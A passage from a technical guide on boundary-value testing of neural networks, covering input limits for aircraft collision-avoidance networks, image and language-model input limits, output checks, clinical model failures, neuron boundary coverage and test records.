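HorizontalCAS, the companion system that advises left and right turns, shows how far apart the limits can be. One of its inputs is the distance to the intruder. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compare the range in the public training data with the distance at which the industry standard requires a system to track head-on traffic. Werner and colleagues require a radio link that reaches at least 20 nautical miles. Together with the half-precision limit, that gives four candidates:

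| Limit | Distance | What a test there checks |
|---|---|---|
| End of the training data | 56,000 ft | How the network begins to extrapolate |
| Largest half-precision number | 65,504 ft | Overflow, if any step stores feet in this format |
| Requirement in the standard | about 85,000 ft | Whether the output is acceptable at the edge of the required range |
| Minimum reach of the radio link | about 122,000 ft | Whether the software handles distant aircraft safely |

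An aircraft 70,000 ft away is within the required range, and the radio can report it, but it is beyond all the training data. If the output there is bad, the system fails a requirement. The developers must either add training data up to 85,000 ft or narrow the ODD and let other code handle distant aircraft. (HorizontalCAS is a proof of concept and does not claim to cover the full standard.) Beyond 85,000 ft, the network does not have to be right, so the tester checks that the surrounding code rejects the value or falls back on a safe default.

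Training data can also extend beyond the specified input limits. Developers may do this on purpose because, as Werner and colleagues note, a broader range of data can make a network more accurate and stable. A test just outside a specified limit then involves no extrapolation, so a good output there is no evidence of how the network behaves beyond its data. The tester needs another set of points at the limits of the training data.

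A sensible rule is to test both sides of every limit that real inputs can reach, and to label each test with the limit it tests. Without the label, a report that the network "failed just above the maximum" could mean a serious fault or no fault.

### Limits that depend on other inputs

The upper limit for the day depends on the month; it is 31 in January but 30 in June. The worked example in *Boundary-Value Analysis* keeps the month at June while raising the day to 31, so its test of the "maximum" uses a date that does not exist. In a physical example from Kaakai and colleagues, takeoff software accepts a speed of Mach 0 and an altitude of 15,000 ft, but an aircraft cannot begin its takeoff at that altitude because no airport has a runway that high.

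Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, derive a dependent limit for VerticalCAS. They count two aircraft as dangerously close when their altitudes differ by less than 100 ft. Suppose the intruder flies level and the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft/min, or 53.3 ft/s. The largest altitude difference that can still shrink to 100 ft within τ seconds is

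h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 · τ)

where 1,500 ft is the limit in the ODD. This gives 100 ft at τ = 0, 633 ft at 10 seconds and 1,500 ft from about 26 seconds upwards. An intruder 1,000 ft above is therefore a possible threat with 30 seconds to go, but not with 10.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the intruder flies level. If it can also climb or descend at 3,200 ft/min, the gap can close twice as fast and the limit at 10 seconds rises to 1,167 ft, so the intruder 1,000 ft above becomes a threat. Stefani and colleagues point out that the formula needs the sum of both rates in this case.

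Their safety analysis leaves out combinations beyond h_max, which is reasonable when the aim is to find dangerous encounters. But a tester should not treat these combinations as impossible. An intruder can easily pass 1,500 ft overhead in normal flight, so the network will receive that input and must produce a sensible output, probably that no manoeuvre is needed. Only impossible combinations should be restricted to the tests of the input checks.

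Many ODDs are tables with one range per row, which makes it easy to leave out limits that depend on other inputs. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their own table format cannot show that one range depends on another. The tester has to write down the formulas for these limits separately.

### Choosing the points and the step

For a single input, a tester uses up to seven points. For a network that takes temperatures from −40 to 60 °C, with a step of 1 °C, they could be:

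| Just below minimum | Minimum | Just above minimum | Nominal | Just below maximum | Maximum | Just above maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −41 | −40 | −39 | 15 | 59 | 60 | 61 |

The nominal value need not be the midpoint.

For whole-number inputs, the natural step between test points is 1. Continuous inputs have no obvious step, and according to Hiroshima University's *How many test cases are enough?*, testers have had to rely on experience to decide how many points to place near a boundary and where. In 2024, researchers there published a method that chooses the points with the best chance of finding a defect in a fixed number of tests. It is for programs whose behaviour changes at a boundary, such as an online checkout that offers free delivery above a certain price. A neural network often has no such change at its input limits, so the method does not directly apply.

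The step has to be large enough that the number format doesn't round it away. Near 56,000, half-precision numbers are 32 apart, so 56,010 becomes 56,000 and the test outside the limit repeats the test at the limit. The step should also be at least as large as the sensor's resolution. If a thermometer reports tenths of a degree, the network will never receive 60.01.

Networks trained on a grid of values need test points between those values. The public VerticalCAS data contain 65 altitudes between −8,000 and 8,000 ft, spaced 250 ft apart on average. Christensen and colleagues checked each of their VerticalCAS networks at all 4,053,465 points of its grid and stored the right answer wherever the network was wrong. This guarantees correct outputs at the grid points but not between them. A step of about half the local spacing puts the inner test point as far as possible from the training examples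 on either side.

The tester should also add a point far beyond the limit, such as the highest value the sensor can report. One small step beyond the limit is not enough to test extrapolation, as the network that imitated x² showed.

Some inputs, such as angles, have numerical limits but no real edge. Bearings of −180° and 180° are the same direction, so both should give the same output. Likewise, 181° is the same direction as −179°. But a network that receives the raw number gets two very different inputs. Christensen and colleagues suggest that this jump causes errors in HorizontalCAS, which has two angles among its inputs. They propose giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle instead, which would remove the jump. They have not tested this, and their results are mixed. In the final systems, the HorizontalCAS networks gave the right answer at 99.65% of grid points on average,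 compared with 97.77% for VerticalCAS, which has no angles.

Yes-or-no inputs and unordered categories have no "just above" value. York University's lecture slides list them among the inputs that boundary-value testing does not suit. If an input has only a few possible values, the tester can try them all.

### How many tests this requires

Each edge test moves only one input from its nominal value. Testing the minimum, the maximum and the points just inside them takes four tests per input. One more test sets every input to its nominal value, which gives 4n + 1 tests for a network with n inputs. Adding the points just outside the limits makes six tests per input, or 6n + 1 in total.

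Testing every combination requires many more tests. With five values for each of n inputs, there are 5ⁿ combinations, or 7ⁿ if each input also includes the two outside points.

| Inputs | 4n + 1 | 6n + 1 | 5ⁿ | 7ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| 4 | 17 | 25 | 625 | 2,401 |
| 20 | 81 | 121 | about 10¹⁴ | about 8 × 10¹⁶ |

The shorter lists rely on what *Boundary-Value Analysis* calls the critical fault assumption, that failures rarely result from two or more faults at once. This claim is about ordinary engineering, and we have little reason to expect it to hold for a network, because the first layer typically adds all the inputs together. Edge tests are still a good start, because a bad output can be traced to one input.

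A small network runs fast enough to test every combination. Christensen and colleagues' VerticalCAS system takes about 46 microseconds per input on a desktop processor, so it could process all 2,401 combinations in about a tenth of a second. With 20 inputs, the 5²⁰ combinations would take about 140 years at the same speed.

Even when the combinations take little compute to run, someone has to judge the outputs, and many of the tests add little. Of the 2,401 combinations, 1,776 contain at least one out-of-range value, which a working range check should reject. According to the York slides, testing all combinations in ordinary software also often produces many tests that find few bugs.

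### The procedure step by step

1. List every input with its unit. Write down its limits in the ODD, the sensor specification, the training data and the number format.
2. Write a formula for each limit that depends on another input.
3. Choose the nominal values, preferably from one real recorded case, so that they fit together. Run the network on them. If a tiny change in any input alters a classifier's answer, the case is next to a decision boundary, so choose another.
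4. Choose a step for each input that is no smaller than the sensor's resolution and that survives rounding in the deployed number format.
5. Write out the 6n + 1 tests. Add points around any other limits that real inputs can reach, and at least one point far outside.
6. Check every test against the formulas from step 2. Mark impossible combinations as tests of the input checks, and change the nominal values if a planned test of the network has become impossible.
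7. Feed the raw values through the whole system, including validation, scaling and clipping, in the deployed number format. Record the raw value, the value that reaches the network and the output.
8. Scale the same values correctly and feed them straight into the network, without validation or clipping. Keep the deployed number format.
9. Repeat step 8 in 32-bit precision.
10. Repeat the tests for each value of any categorical input.

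Comparing the runs helps locate a fault. If the output is bad in step 7 but good in step 8, the tester should look at the preprocessing code. If it is good in step 7 but bad in step 8, the preprocessing is protecting the network from a value it cannot handle, and a later change to that code could expose the problem. A large difference between steps 8 and 9 suggests a problem with the number format.

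### Example: the four inputs of VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS uses nine networks, one for each piece of advice that it may have given a moment earlier. Each network has four continuous inputs: the intruder's altitude relative to the pilot's own aircraft, the vertical rates of the two aircraft, and τ. Published ranges for these inputs differ widely:

| Source of the ranges | Relative altitude (ft) | Vertical rates (ft/min) | τ (s) |
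|---|---|---|---|
| Public training data | ±8,000 | ±6,000 | 0 to 40 |
| Werner and colleagues | ±10,000 | ±5,000 | 0 to 60 |
| Stefani and colleagues, simulated encounters | ±2,800 | ±3,200 (intruder always level) | 0 to 40 |
| Stefani and colleagues, altitude formula | ±1,500 | ±3,200 | 0 to 60 |

Some of the differences have good reasons. Werner and colleagues calculate the altitude limit from the other two limits, since two aircraft approaching each other vertically at 5,000 ft/min each can close a gap of 10,000 ft in 60 seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used an earlier set of networks that took values of τ up to 80 seconds and left out the intruder's vertical rate. A test report therefore has to state which version of the network and which input ranges the tester used.

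The example below uses the ranges in the last row of the table. In the same paper, Stefani and colleagues divide the altitude range into 100 bins, each vertical rate into 32 and τ into 60. The bin widths provide convenient steps of 30 ft, 200 ft/min and 1 second:

| Input | Just below minimum | Minimum | Just above minimum | Nominal | Just below maximum | Maximum | Just above maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
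| Relative altitude (ft) | −1,530 | −1,500 | −1,470 | 90 | 1,470 | 1,500 | 1,530 |
| Own vertical rate (ft/min) | −3,400 | −3,200 | −3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,200 | 3,400 |
| Intruder's vertical rate (ft/min) | −3,400 | −3,200 | −3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,200 | 3,400 |
| τ (s) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 59 | 60 | 61 |

For example, the test of the maximum altitude uses inputs of 1,500 ft, 0 ft/min, 0 ft/min and 30 seconds. There are 17 tests within the limits, and adding the points outside the limits brings the total to 25.

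An altitude difference of 90 ft is a better nominal value than zero, the midpoint of the range. When both aircraft fly level at the same height, climbing and descending should be equally good, so the network is at or near a decision boundary and a tiny change could reverse its advice. A difference of 90 ft avoids this tie and is small enough to be dangerous even at τ = 0, where the formula for h_max gives 100 ft.

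With the intruder 90 ft above, however, the two aircraft move apart if the pilot's own aircraft descends steeply (near −3,200 ft/min) or the intruder climbs steeply. Tests near these vertical-rate limits therefore cover only harmless encounters. To test the same limits in a dangerous encounter, the tester repeats the six tests with the intruder 90 ft below.

The limits in the example also differ from those of the public training data. Even the test points outside the altitude and vertical rate limits are well within the data, so they do not test extrapolation. But the data for τ end at 40 seconds, so all three test points near 60 seconds are beyond the training data. The tester needs three more tests at 39, 40 and 41 seconds, which brings the total to 34 tests per network, or 306 for all nine.

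The tests at 60 seconds also show why it matters to run each point with and without preprocessing. A common file format for collision-avoidance networks stores each input's minimum and maximum from training, and programs that read the file can clip inputs to that range. With clipping on, 41, 59, 60 and 61 seconds all reach the network as 40 seconds and give identical outputs. The system is then treating an intruder 60 seconds away as if it were 40 seconds away, even though the results look stable. Without clipping, the tester sees how the network itself extrapolates.

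Unit errors can also produce false failures. The public data give vertical rates in feet per second, with limits of ±100. A tester who enters a rate of 3,200 feet per minute without converting it to 53.3 feet per second will test at 32 times the limit and may report a failure that has nothing to do with the network.

### Limits for images

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so the formula 4n + 1 gives 602,113 edge tests. Almost all would be pointless, because ordinary photographs contain plenty of completely black or white pixels and setting one more to 0 or 255 rarely makes a meaningful difference. An entirely black image is worth testing once, since a camera produces this image when its lens cap is on.

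Testers can instead set limits on properties of the whole image. Kaakai and colleagues list brightness, contrast and blur among the parameters of an operational design domain (ODD) for optical sensors. Werner and colleagues add that conditions such as the weather in an image belong in the ODD even though the network never receives them as separate numbers. With brightness, blur and object size as inputs, the 4n + 1 formula gives only 13 tests per scene.

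For object size, the tester has to convert a physical limit into pixels. Suppose a car has to detect pedestrians at distances of 4.25 to 85 metres. In a simple camera model, an object's height in the image is

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height / distance

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is 400 pixels high at the near limit and 20 at the far limit. If the preprocessing code shrinks the image to a third of its width and height, the network has to recognise a pedestrian at the far limit from fewer than 7 pixels of height. A tester who set the minimum height at 20 pixels in the shrunken images would test no pedestrians beyond about 28 metres and would miss most of the required range.

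Some image properties have fewer than seven test points. Blur cannot go below zero, so it has no test point just below its minimum. Limits can also depend on each other, as they do in VerticalCAS. A camera often needs a longer exposure in the dark, which increases motion blur, so a very dark image with no blur may be unrealistic.

A tester can darken or blur existing photographs by computer. This keeps the rest of the scene the same, so it is clear which property changed the output. But a photograph darkened this way lacks the grainy noise of a real night photograph, so real images taken near the limits are a useful check on the artificial ones.

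### Limits for language models

A language model receives text as tokens, pieces of text that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. Input length and token rarity provide more useful limits than these numbers, because the order of the numbers has no meaning. Testing the first and last token numbers can still catch an indexing mistake in the code.

The shortest input is an empty one, though the network usually still receives some tokens because the surrounding software adds instructions and markers to whatever the user types. The context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once, sets the upper limit. It typically has to hold the added text and the answer as well as the user's text. If the window is 8,192 tokens, the software adds 20 and the developers reserve 1,000 for the answer, the user's text can be up to 7,172 tokens long. The tester would then try inputs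 of 0, 1, 7,171, 7,172 and 7,173 tokens, and one of ordinary length.

At 7,173 tokens, some software returns an error and some silently cuts off part of the text. Like clipping, this truncation may leave the output looking normal, so the tester can check for it by putting one fact at the beginning of the text and another at the end, then asking for both.

A model may accept a long input without using it well. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) hid a fact in a long text and asked questions that shared few words with it, so that the models could not just search for a matching phrase. The models accepted at least 128,000 tokens, but at 32,000 most of them scored less than half as well as on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Those models are now nearly two years old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show why a tester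 should also try lengths well below the official maximum, such as a quarter and a half of it.

For rare tokens, the classic work is *Fishing for Magikarp* by Land and Bartolo (2024). Developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so some tokens hardly ever appear in training. Land and Bartolo used the model's weights to list tokens that seemed under-trained, then prompted the model to repeat each one, which a model often cannot do if it has barely seen the token. They found under-trained tokens in a wide range of models.

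A tester with access to the weights can use the same method to find rare tokens in the vocabulary. Some of the tokens that Land and Bartolo found are unreachable, meaning that the preprocessing software never produces them from ordinary text because it always splits the text another way. A test that skips preprocessing and feeds token numbers to the network may fail on such a token even though no user could trigger the failure by typing.

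## Judging and recording the outputs

A tester can judge a network's outputs in the middle of an input's range by comparing them with labelled examples. Few such examples exist near the limits of the range, and there may be none beyond them, so the test oracle problem (how to decide whether an output is correct) is hardest for boundary-value tests.

Asking an expert for the expected answer for every test case takes too long. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) generated 177,507 test cases for one medical prediction task, and doctors reviewed 18 of them. For the rest, the team inferred the expected answers from normal ranges in the medical literature.

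Most edge tests therefore have to rely on partial checks, such as an acceptable range for the output, and a wrong output may still pass all of them.

### Checks on a single output

The simplest check is whether an output falls within a fixed range. A braking distance cannot be negative, and a specification might also set a maximum of 120 metres for speeds up to 130 km/h. Safety limits can be checked the same way. In *Fuzzing the brain*, Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested networks that turn a camera image into a pulse for each electrode of a visual prosthesis, an implant that electrically stimulates the retina or the brain. For the retinal implant, they allowed at most 0.628 microcoulombs of charge per electrode, 6 milliamperes of total current and 100 active electrodes. A tester can flag a total of 7 milliamperes without knowing the ideal pulses for the image.

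A range check is useless if the network's last step, such as a sigmoid or a softmax, already keeps the output within the range. If the bank's network ends in a sigmoid, its approval probability will fall between 0 and 1 even for an applicant aged 7,000. The tester can instead compare the score that goes into the sigmoid with the scores on the training data. An unusual score is a reason to investigate, though it does not prove a fault.

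Clipping the output hides faults in a similar way. According to Downing and colleagues, implant developers typically rely on the device to clip, rescale or drop unsafe pulses. This protects the patient but conceals whether the network's own output was safe, so the tester should record the output before and after any correction.

Physical and logical constraints can catch outputs that are each in range but impossible together. In the implants, a pulse has two phases of p milliseconds each, and both must fit into one period of the pulse frequency f (in hertz):

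2p ≤ 1000 / f

A pulse with two 12-millisecond phases fits within the 25-millisecond period at 40 Hz, but not within the 20-millisecond period at 50 Hz. Constraints between outputs can also catch errors when a sigmoid has already bounded each output. If a network predicts that a patient has a 30% risk of dying within 24 hours and a 20% risk within 48 hours, both numbers are valid probabilities, but at least one must be wrong.

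NaN and infinity, which often come from overflow, need their own check. Programming languages generally treat "greater than" and "less than" comparisons with NaN as false, so a test that fails only outputs below 0 or above 120 will miss NaN, while a test that passes only outputs from 0 to 120 will catch it. The sigmoid of NaN is also NaN, so checking for NaN is useful even for bounded outputs.

Other code can remove a NaN before the tester sees it. In Python, max(0, NaN) gives 0, but max(NaN, 0) gives NaN, so the order of the arguments in a clipping routine determines whether the fault stays visible. A classifier that reports only its top class may also output a class when all its scores are NaN, so the tester should record the scores too.

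### Checks that compare neighbouring tests

Some faults appear only when a tester compares outputs, as with the network that gave 85 metres at both 120 and 130 km/h. Since braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, the distance at 130 should be about (130/120)² = 1.17 times as long, or 100 metres. A simple rule is to flag any output that changes by less than half the expected amount. An unchanged output can also be correct, as with a pump already at full power, so applying the rule requires some knowledge of the task.

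Checking whether an output changes in the right direction requires less knowledge than checking its exact value. If the predicted stopping distance falls from 99 to 96 metres as speed rises from 129 to 130 km/h, something is wrong, whatever the exact distances should be. But the expected direction can reverse within the input range. Both very low and very high body temperatures are dangerous, so a patient's predicted risk should fall as temperature rises towards normal and then increase again. The tester therefore needs one rule for temperatures below normal and another for those above it.

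The third comparison looks for jumps. Suppose the network gives 98, 100 and 140 metres at 129, 130 and 131 km/h. The distance rises by 2 metres in the first step and by 40 in the second, which is far too much for a change of 1 km/h unless the software is supposed to switch to a cautious default above 130 km/h. In a classifier, a change of class may mark an ordinary decision boundary.

### High confidence and disagreement with a reference

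If someone types an age of 650 instead of 65, the bank's network may be 99.9% confident that it should approve the loan. This is unsurprising for a standard ReLU classifier, given Hein and colleagues' theorem. A tester can set a maximum confidence for such inputs, such as 90%, and flag anything higher. The check should apply to inputs far beyond the training data, which are not always the ones beyond the specified limit.

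A reference model gives the tester a second answer to compare. For braking distance, a physics formula will do:

distance = v² / (2 · μ · g)

where v is the speed in metres per second, μ is the friction between tyre and road, and g is 9.81 m/s². With a friction of 0.7, the formula gives about 95 metres at 130 km/h. It ignores worn brakes and slopes, so a network output of 100 metres is no cause for concern, but 60 metres is.

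Another network can serve as the reference when no formula exists. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a method that searches for inputs on which several networks for the same task give different outputs. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) notes that this finds errors without hand-labelled inputs. If two networks give different classes for an input that has only one right answer, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which.

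Agreement between networks is much weaker evidence, because networks trained on the same data can have the same weakness. Pias and colleagues tested three neural networks of different designs, and all three failed to recognise dangerously slow breathing, so comparing them with each other would not have exposed the fault.

### Clinical models and worsening vital signs

Pias and colleagues' study shows how serious flat and wrong-direction responses can be. The models used 48 hours of measurements to predict whether a patient in intensive care would die in hospital. The main data set contained 21,139 patient records, 13.2% of which ended in death. The team compared logistic regression (a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid) with two versions of a long short-term memory (LSTM) neural network, which reads a series of measurements in order. The channel-wise version processes each vital sign separately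 before combining them. The team later tested a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

The tests began with the records of five real patients who survived and had healthy vital signs. The team changed one vital sign at a time, in steps of 1, from the lowest to the highest value in the data set. They added natural variation over the 48 hours and left the other measurements unchanged. These tests resemble edge tests but cover the whole range. Each individual value stayed within the recorded limits, so the failures cannot be due to exceeding them.

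If a vital sign stayed at a critical level, the team expected the model to predict death. They counted a prediction as an alarm when the risk score passed a threshold (0.22 for the two LSTMs). Other tests changed several vital signs at once. The team also created 12 cases of gradual decline by repeatedly adjusting a healthy patient's record in the direction that most increased the LSTM's error. Two doctors confirmed that all 12 deserved a high risk score.

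| Test cases | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign at a critical level | 37.7% correct | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs at critical levels | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Gradual decline | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The channel-wise LSTM gave nearly flat responses to several vital signs. Its risk score was only 0.01 to 0.08 for body temperatures below 34 °C, and it barely changed with blood glucose. When the team raised six vital signs to critically high levels together, logistic regression predicted a lower risk than for the healthy patient in every case. The transformer did better than the LSTMs and predicted higher risk for both high and low systolic blood pressure, but it missed high temperatures and slow breathing. All these models produce scores between 0 and 1, so a range check would not have caught any of these failures.

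A network that predicted five-year breast cancer survival had a similar problem. The team varied tumour size from 0 to 986 mm, the range in the data, and the network never flagged a high risk. The largest sizes are hardly realistic, but the network also failed to flag the risk at ordinary sizes.

The accuracy figures depend on a crude oracle. A patient with one critical vital sign for two days does not always die, and changing only one of two related measurements, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, can produce an unlikely set of readings. The flat and wrong-direction responses are stronger evidence because judging them does not require knowing whether a particular patient would have died, only that risk should rise as a vital sign gets worse.

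The study also shows that simple rebalancing may not make up for a shortage of extreme examples. The team retrained networks with extra synthetic records from the rarer outcome, or with more weight on the real ones, and saw little improvement, which they attribute to the limited range of the original records.

### How a NaN check produced false alarms

Checks can also fail by rejecting correct outputs. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) measured both kinds of error on 26 small GPU programs, each of which carries out one operation used in neural networks, such as softmax or matrix multiplication. Sixteen of the programs were correct. Sarkar put bugs into the other 10, copying mistakes that language models typically make when they write such code. The study compared seven ways of choosing test inputs, running each one eight times on every program, for a total of 1,456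 runs.

| Strategy | Test inputs | Buggy cases caught (of 80) | False alarms (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | Zero, very small and very large numbers, infinity, NaN | 99% | 94% |
| Injected NaN | 5% of values replaced by NaN, infinity or zero | 94% | 73% |
| Boundary shapes | Arrays with a dimension of 1, 3 or 7 | 78% | 0% |
| 32-bit only | Default sizes in 32-bit precision | 74% | 0% |
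| 16-bit only | Default sizes in half precision | 74% | 2% |
| Default | A mix of boundary and ordinary sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Ordinary shapes | Arrays with a dimension of 128, 256 or 512 | 64% | 0% |

"Boundary" here refers to the size of an array, not the numbers in it. Size matters because these programs process data in fixed-size blocks and have to ignore any unused places in the last block. Suppose a softmax program uses blocks of four and receives the scores 1, 2 and 3. The highest score should get a confidence of 66.5%, but it gets 64.4% if the code counts the empty place as a fourth score of 0. With four scores, there is no empty place and the bug has no effect. Tests with ordinary shapes caught none of the cases for the two softmax bugs of this kind, while tests with boundary shapes caught 100% for one and 62% for the other.

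Boundary shapes caught 78% of the buggy cases and ordinary shapes caught 64%, but this difference understates the benefit of boundary shapes. Half of the 80 buggy cases came from five bugs that every strategy caught every time. Of the other 40 cases, boundary shapes caught 22 and ordinary shapes caught 11.

The 94% false alarm rate came from how the test program handled NaN. If an input contains NaN, a correct program will often return NaN, as Sarkar's reference programs did. But the test program counted any NaN in the output as a failure, without comparing it to the reference output. Sarkar proposes accepting NaN when the reference returns NaN for the same input, but he had not yet made this change.

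The same flaw makes the 99% hard to interpret. A check that fails 94% of cases on correct programs would probably fail most cases on buggy programs even if the bugs had no effect, so the result is weak evidence that extreme values are better at finding bugs.

Boundary shapes were not always better than the default mix. One buggy program computed attention, the operation by which a transformer weighs the parts of its input against each other, but left out a scaling factor of 1/√D, where D is the length of the vectors it compares. Boundary shapes caught the bug in 25% of cases and the default mix in 50%. One possible reason is that the factor is close to 1 when D is small, and exactly 1 when D is 1, so leaving it out changes the output little or not at all.

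Sarkar tested individual operations rather than trained networks, and the bugs were his own. The results support using unusually small arrays to test the code that runs a network, but they provide no evidence about how learned weights respond to extreme inputs.

### What should happen to an outlier

The right output for an outlier is often a rejection, a warning, a safe default or a bounded answer (the answer for the nearest accepted value) rather than a prediction. Developers have to choose between these policies before testing, because an output that is correct under one can be wrong under another.

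| Behaviour | Example | The test fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | The bank's software passes an application from a 70-year-old to a member of staff | The network's decision goes to the customer |
| Warning | A hospital system shows a risk score with a note that the temperature is outside the tested range | The score appears without the note |
| Safe default | A car whose speed sensor fails assumes the longest braking distance | The car uses a shorter distance |
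| Bounded answer | Collision-avoidance software treats an aircraft 60,000 ft away as if it were 56,000 ft away | The advice differs from the advice at 56,000 ft |

Rejection suits the bank because a person can take over and the answer is not urgent. A car cannot stop giving braking distances mid-journey, so it needs a safe default. A warning helps only if someone has time to read it and knows what to do.

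Clipping out-of-range inputs to the nearest limit is easy to program but can be dangerous. Treating a distant aircraft as slightly closer is usually cautious, but treating a speed of 140 km/h as 130 makes the estimated braking distance too short. Clipping also turns error codes into believable measurements. If the code clips a thermometer's −999 to −40 °C, the network receives a reading for a very cold day instead of a sign of a fault. The system should therefore reject error codes or use a safe default, even if it clips other outliers.

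Range checks on single inputs cannot detect unusual combinations, such as the 24-year-old applicant with an income of €150,000. Pias and colleagues discuss keeping unusual patients away from a model, either by using medical rules to deal with the obvious emergencies first or by using a separate detector to look for patients who differ greatly from the training data. The rules take a lot of work to write, and an overly strict detector sends too many patients to the staff. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, suggest a guard based on regions where the network has been proven to always give the same answer. Inputs outside those regions would be trusted less.

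Any guard that rejects outliers needs tests on both sides of its limit, because one that rejected every input would pass a test that used only outliers.

### Neuron boundary coverage

The checks so far use a network's outputs, but researchers have also tried to judge a set of tests by the network's internal activity. *DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage for this purpose. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) then proposed several finer measures, including neuron boundary coverage, which applies the idea of input limits to the network's internal units.

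The tester first runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest output of each unit. The tester then runs a set of tests T and counts the units that go above their recorded maximum and those that go below their recorded minimum:

NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2N)

where U is the number of units that go above their maximum in at least one test, L is the number that go below their minimum, and N is the number of units. Suppose a network has two units with training outputs of 0.2 to 3.0 and 0 to 5.0. If one test raises the first unit to 3.4 and nothing else leaves its range, the coverage is 1/4, or 25%.

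Full coverage is usually impossible in a ReLU network. A unit that output zero for at least one training example cannot go any lower, so its lower region can never be covered. If this is true of every unit, the highest possible coverage is 50%.

Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause wrong answers, to ordinary test images. For LeNet-4, a small network that reads handwritten digits, one attack raised neuron boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. They concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a better chance of finding defects. But the adversarial images also doubled the size of the test set, and any new images might have raised coverage. Another attack, which they called arguably the most effective, raised coverage of the image network VGG-19 only from 2.8% to 2.9%.

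Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, ran the missing comparison on language models. They added either texts that the model got wrong or texts with similar small changes that it still got right. The increases in neuron boundary coverage, in percentage points, were almost the same:

| Type of language model | Texts with wrong answers | Texts with harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
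| Decoder-only | 22.1 | 21.6 |
| Encoder-only | 19.8 | 19.3 |
| Encoder-decoder | 19.9 | 20.8 |

Most of the increase therefore came from adding new texts, whether or not the model got them wrong. Coverage was better at measuring variety. For the language model Llama-2, 5,000 different texts gave a coverage of 45.0%, while 5,000 made by slightly altering a small selection of texts gave 26.3%.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tested whether sets of images with higher coverage also revealed more distinct faults in image classifiers. For four of the networks, each tested with five sizes of image set, only 3 of the 20 correlations for neuron boundary coverage were statistically significant, and one of those was negative. A direct measure of how varied the images were did better, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.39.

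*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed an earlier finding that coverage-guided tests were less effective than gradient-based methods, which change an input in the direction that most increases the network's error. But retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the faults that the coverage-guided tests had found, so coverage may still help testers find some faults that gradient-based methods miss.

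Downing and colleagues' most successful searches measured outputs directly, trying to cover either the range of possible outputs or the range of distances from a safety limit. These searches found more violations, spread over more electrodes, than searches guided by neuron coverage. A tester can use neuron boundary coverage to see whether edge tests push the units' activations outside the range seen in training, but it is a poor substitute for checking the outputs.

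### The test record

A useful record lets someone else repeat the test and locate any fault. It includes the limit under test, the raw and clipped values, the output, the number format, and the exact versions of the preprocessing code and the model. The model version matters because retraining can change every weight.

The margin shows how close the output came to its own limit. Downing and colleagues calculate it by dividing the measured quantity by the maximum allowed. A ratio above 1 is a violation, so a charge of 0.5 microcoulombs against a limit of 0.628, which gives 0.80, is safe. The ratio does not work for a limit of zero, such as the shortest possible braking distance, so the tester records the difference instead. Margins are also worth recording for passing tests, since near misses can help testers choose later corner-case tests.

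Severity is a separate judgement about how much harm the error could do and how likely the input is in real use. An output can be far from its limit and still be dangerously wrong.

The number of failures can also be misleading. Downing and colleagues warn that a search that has found one impossible pulse can then produce thousands of small variations of it. Grouping records by failed check and likely cause is more informative than the total.

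The following record is for the braking-distance network that gave 85 metres at both 120 and 130 km/h. The tester also ran the network without clipping, which showed that the preprocessing code caused most of the error:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Speed |
| Limit tested | Specified maximum, 130 km/h |
| Raw value | 130 km/h |
| Value after clipping | 120 km/h, the highest speed in the training data |
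| Output | 85.0 m (97.6 m without clipping) |
| Check failed | Flat response: 85.0 m at 120, 129 and 130 km/h, but about 100 m expected at 130 |
| Margin to the output limit | 35.0 m below the maximum of 120 m (ratio 0.71) |
| Severity | High: about 15 m too short at a speed that cars often reach |
| Model version | Network 2.3, preprocessing 1.8, half precision |

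## Searching for sudden output changes inside the input range

Edge tests check a network at the limits of its inputs, but its output can change sharply inside the range, at a point no specification mentions. A braking-distance network might give 53 metres at 97 km/h and 71 metres at 98 km/h. Tests at 0 and 130 km/h would not reveal this jump. Much of the research on "boundary testing" of deep learning is about finding such points, which in a classifier are decision boundaries, not input limits.

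If speed is the only input, a tester can try every value from 0 to 130 km/h in steps of 0.1 and look for jumps in the output. With six inputs and 100 values of each, there are 10¹² combinations, which is usually too many to run. Testers therefore have to search for sudden changes by trying only some combinations, and a search that finds none does not prove that there are none.

### The program derivative

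In *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto measure how sharply a program's output changes between two inputs a and b. Their measure, the program derivative, is the distance between the outputs divided by the distance between the inputs:

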